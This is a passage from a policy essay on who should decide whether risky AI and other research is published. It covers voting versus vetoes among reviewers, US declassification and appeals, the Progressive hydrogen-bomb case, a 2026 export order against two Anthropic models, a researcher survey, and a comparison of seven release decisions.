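If only laboratories that could publish a method can vote on whether to release it, the vote may favour release, because laboratories that thought the work too dangerous may never have developed the method. The people an attack would hurt wouldn't have a vote either.

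The main objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decisions in Vietnam. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already conform too much, and that another rule in favour of conformity would slow progress. It also claims that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are well known, so well-meaning people are rarely the ones who cause harm.

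This argument is persuasive for most research, where others can correct a mistake after publication, but less so for AI, where the dangers are often in dispute. Well-meaning researchers disagreed about the dangers of releasing GPT-2 and still disagree about the dangers of publishing interpretability research.

### Vetoes and shared mistakes

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If nine reviewers must all approve a harmless paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they will block it 61% of the time. Conjecture's policy has this weakness, since every member of a private project must agree before the company can make it public.

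A majority vote can do better than vetoes even if publishing harmful work is much worse than blocking harmless work. Suppose 20 papers in 1,000 are harmful, and publishing one is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If each reviewer had a veto, they would block about 600 harmless papers and almost never release a harmful one. A majority vote would block about one harmless paper and release a harmful one about once in every 56,000 papers. The total loss per 1,000 papers is equivalent to blocking about 600 harmless papers with vetoes and about two with a majority vote.

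These figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. But reviewers read the same papers and may rely on the same tests, so a test that misses a danger could mislead all nine. The table keeps each reviewer's error rate at 10% and changes only how much of that error they share.

| Source of the errors | Chance of a wrong result if any one can publish, or any one can block | Chance of a wrong result by majority vote |
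|---|---|---|
| All independent | 61% | 0.09% |
| Half from a flaw that misleads everyone | 42% | 5% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% |

When reviewers make the same mistakes, both the curse and the veto problem are less severe, but voting also loses most of its benefit. Adding a tenth reviewer with the same training and evidence would therefore help very little. A board would do better to recruit people who know different things and ask them to write down their views before they hear anyone else's.

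### How the US government ends its secrets

Governments have long had to decide what to keep secret and for how long. The main US rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. On paper they include much of what a research group would need:

- An official can classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.
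- If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must not classify the information.
- The official must set a date or event that will end the secrecy. If they can't, the limit is normally ten years, though they can choose up to 25.
- Nobody may use classification to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.
- Agencies should encourage people with access to challenge improper secrecy, and must protect them from retaliation.

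The rule about doubt is weaker than it looks because it gives nobody a right to sue the government. The time limits also have exceptions. Historically valuable records become public after 25 years even if no one has reviewed them, but agencies can exempt nine kinds of information, including anything that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction or would impair US code-making and code-breaking. Most of these exemptions should end after 50 years, but key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

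The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a private laboratory's paper would normally fall outside it. Its time limits would also be far too long for most AI research. A ten-year limit would have kept GPT-2 secret until 2029.

### The appeals panel

Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document. If the agency refuses to release it, the person can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), made up of experts and senior officials. The panel decides by majority, and only the President can overturn its decisions.

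The panel often disagrees with the agencies. Between 1996 and 2015 it reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more of the text in over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). This suggests that agencies are often too cautious about their own secrets. It doesn't show that they wrongly withhold three-quarters of them, because people choose which refusals to appeal.

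The panel is also slow. In the 2019 fiscal year it decided 24 appeals while 1,286 were waiting, and the backlog had grown from 221 in 2010 (ISCAP, 2019). At that rate, it would need about 54 years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another appeal. In August 2026 the panel released 38 documents, the newest from 1975, in an appeal that ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* lists as number 2008-026. If the number gives the year of filing, the appeal took about 18 years. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers dominates the process. This may be because few other people can wait that long.

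Agencies cause much of the delay. The government's Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the panel still had over 1,200 appeals, more than half of which arose because an agency missed a deadline. Under new procedures, the panel can vote to send these cases back to the agencies and track their progress. This would shorten the panel's list but return people to the agency that missed the deadline.

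Another part of the 2009 order handles missed deadlines better. When old records contain several agencies' secrets, each agency normally has a year to decide about its own, and it loses its claim to keep them secret if it misses the deadline. A similar rule for appeals would stop agencies from winning by doing nothing, though it could lead to the release of something dangerous because an office was overworked.

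### The hydrogen bomb article

US courts have a stronger presumption against secrecy. The Supreme Court applies a "heavy presumption" that a *prior restraint*, an order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not met its burden of proof.

Eight years later, the magazine *The Progressive* tested that presumption. In February 1979 it sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March.

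Morland said all the information in his article was already public, but Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, found that some vital concepts were not. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

Warren's main argument was a "disparity of risk". Wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. This is the threshold formula with an enormous value for H, which can outweigh almost any presumption. Warren also found that the harm would be "direct, immediate and irreparable", though it's hard to see how it could be immediate, since another country would first have to build the bomb.

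The case also shows how hard it is for a judge to assess technical evidence. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided that this would only add more opinions on both sides. Instead, he offered mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge, who would report within ten days. Both sides had to agree, and when they didn't, he issued the injunction.

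Secrecy then made the court less accountable. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but his written answer was classified, so the defendants couldn't read it. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it. Another newspaper published a private citizen's letter explaining the secret. The government dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

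The courts therefore delayed the article by about eight months. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, because they think four governments knew the secret and had each chosen to keep it. But the magazine answered to a court and the governments mostly didn't, so it is hard to say which acted with less oversight.

### What courts might allow for AI

Mark and Scher think that a US law classifying AI research would be a prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show that a paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A working attack on hospital computers might meet this test, but the theoretical ideas that MIRI kept secret almost certainly wouldn't, because any harm from them would come years later, through other people's work.

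The government would probably have more power over trained models. Mark and Scher expect the constitutional right to free speech to protect algorithms but not model weights. They also think courts would accept a licensing system for models if it had proper procedures. But Congress would have to create the system, and the agency running it might struggle to keep up with AI. Some weights could already be illegal to publish. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* suggests that the Atomic Energy Act might cover an open model if people can extract nuclear secrets from it.

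These are predictions about unsettled law. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged the rule requiring a licence to export encryption software, and a district court agreed that the software was speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government stopped the release of two AI models without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did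 the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written support for its position (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

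The government acted quickly, which could be vital if a model were helping attackers, and the danger may have been real. But under the 2009 order, an official classifying a document would have had to be able to describe the damage and to set an end date. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have done either publicly for Fable.

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed the order asking developers to volunteer their models for review. The White House said the order did not create a licensing system. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* argues that one now exists in practice. It cites a report that the commerce secretary warned OpenAI's Sam Altman not to release a new model without approval.

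Officials, like companies, can have improper motives. In a separate dispute, EFF argued that the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic to punish an uncooperative company rather than to protect national security. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair.

### What AI researchers accept

A decision-maker also needs the cooperation of researchers, who can often publish without asking anyone. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, between OpenAI's third and fourth releases of GPT-2.

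In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly. The survey described this review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, so people who agreed may still oppose a board that can stop a paper.

Most researchers (84%) thought a paper must always include a general description of its methods, but only 22% thought its authors must always share the trained model. Researchers would therefore probably accept a stricter default for weights than for papers.

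The survey also asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. An independent scientific board might therefore get more cooperation from researchers than a military agency, even if both made the same decisions.

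Only 17% of the people contacted took part in the survey, and opinions may have changed a lot in the seven years since. In a similar survey in 2016, 47% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 68% in 2019, although the two surveys defined safety differently. People who gave safety a higher priority were more likely to support review before publication.

### The seven cases compared

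| Case | Default | Who had the burden of proof | What led to reassessment | Who decided | Could outsiders check or appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Withholding, then release | Supporters of release, then people who feared misuse | A six-month review date, partners' findings and rival models | OpenAI | Four partners could study the larger models, but nobody could appeal |
| MIRI and Conjecture | Withholding | Anyone who wanted to publish | MIRI named nothing; Conjecture planned to review its rules every quarter | Staff, with outside approval at Conjecture | No |
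| Google DeepMind's papers | Release, then reportedly withholding for some papers | Reviewers, then researchers | A six-month wait for some papers | The company | No |
| Bird flu and protein papers | Flu: release. Protein data: vetted access | Flu: people who wanted to withhold. Protein data: applicants | Flu: new evidence. Protein data: a fall in risk, with no announced review date | Flu: the health secretary, on a board's advice, and the journals. Protein data: the authors and *Science*, then IBBIS for each applicant | Flu: the board published its reasons but met in private. Protein data: vetted researchers can check, and rejected applicants can reply |
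| December weaknesses | Withholding | In practice, anyone who wants publication | Nothing announced | Anthropic and OpenAI, after consulting the government | A British agency confirmed the discovery, but there is no known appeal |
| gpt-oss | Withholding until OpenAI had tested it | OpenAI | Two delays before release, but no way to recall the weights afterwards | OpenAI | Outside experts could comment but not stop the release |
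| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withholding unless it was safe enough | Staff who wanted to release it | Poor alignment tests; OpenAI later released a different model | OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the test scores |

In every case except bird flu, the people who produced the work, or their employer, made at least part of the decision, and often all of it. The bird flu board was independent of the researchers but could only advise.

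The cases differ most in their defaults, but a default of withholding didn't always lead to secrecy. OpenAI had tests that a model could pass, and it released gpt-oss after two short delays. MIRI doubted that anyone could tell in advance which ideas were safe, and it kept most of its work secret for years.

Reassessment was more reliable when someone had set a date for it, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. The flu board met again only because officials chose to reconvene it.

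None of the seven let outsiders appeal to an independent body that could reverse the decision. Several let selected outsiders see the evidence, which companies can accept more easily because they keep the final say. The declassification panel can overrule an agency, but an appeal to it may take more than a decade.
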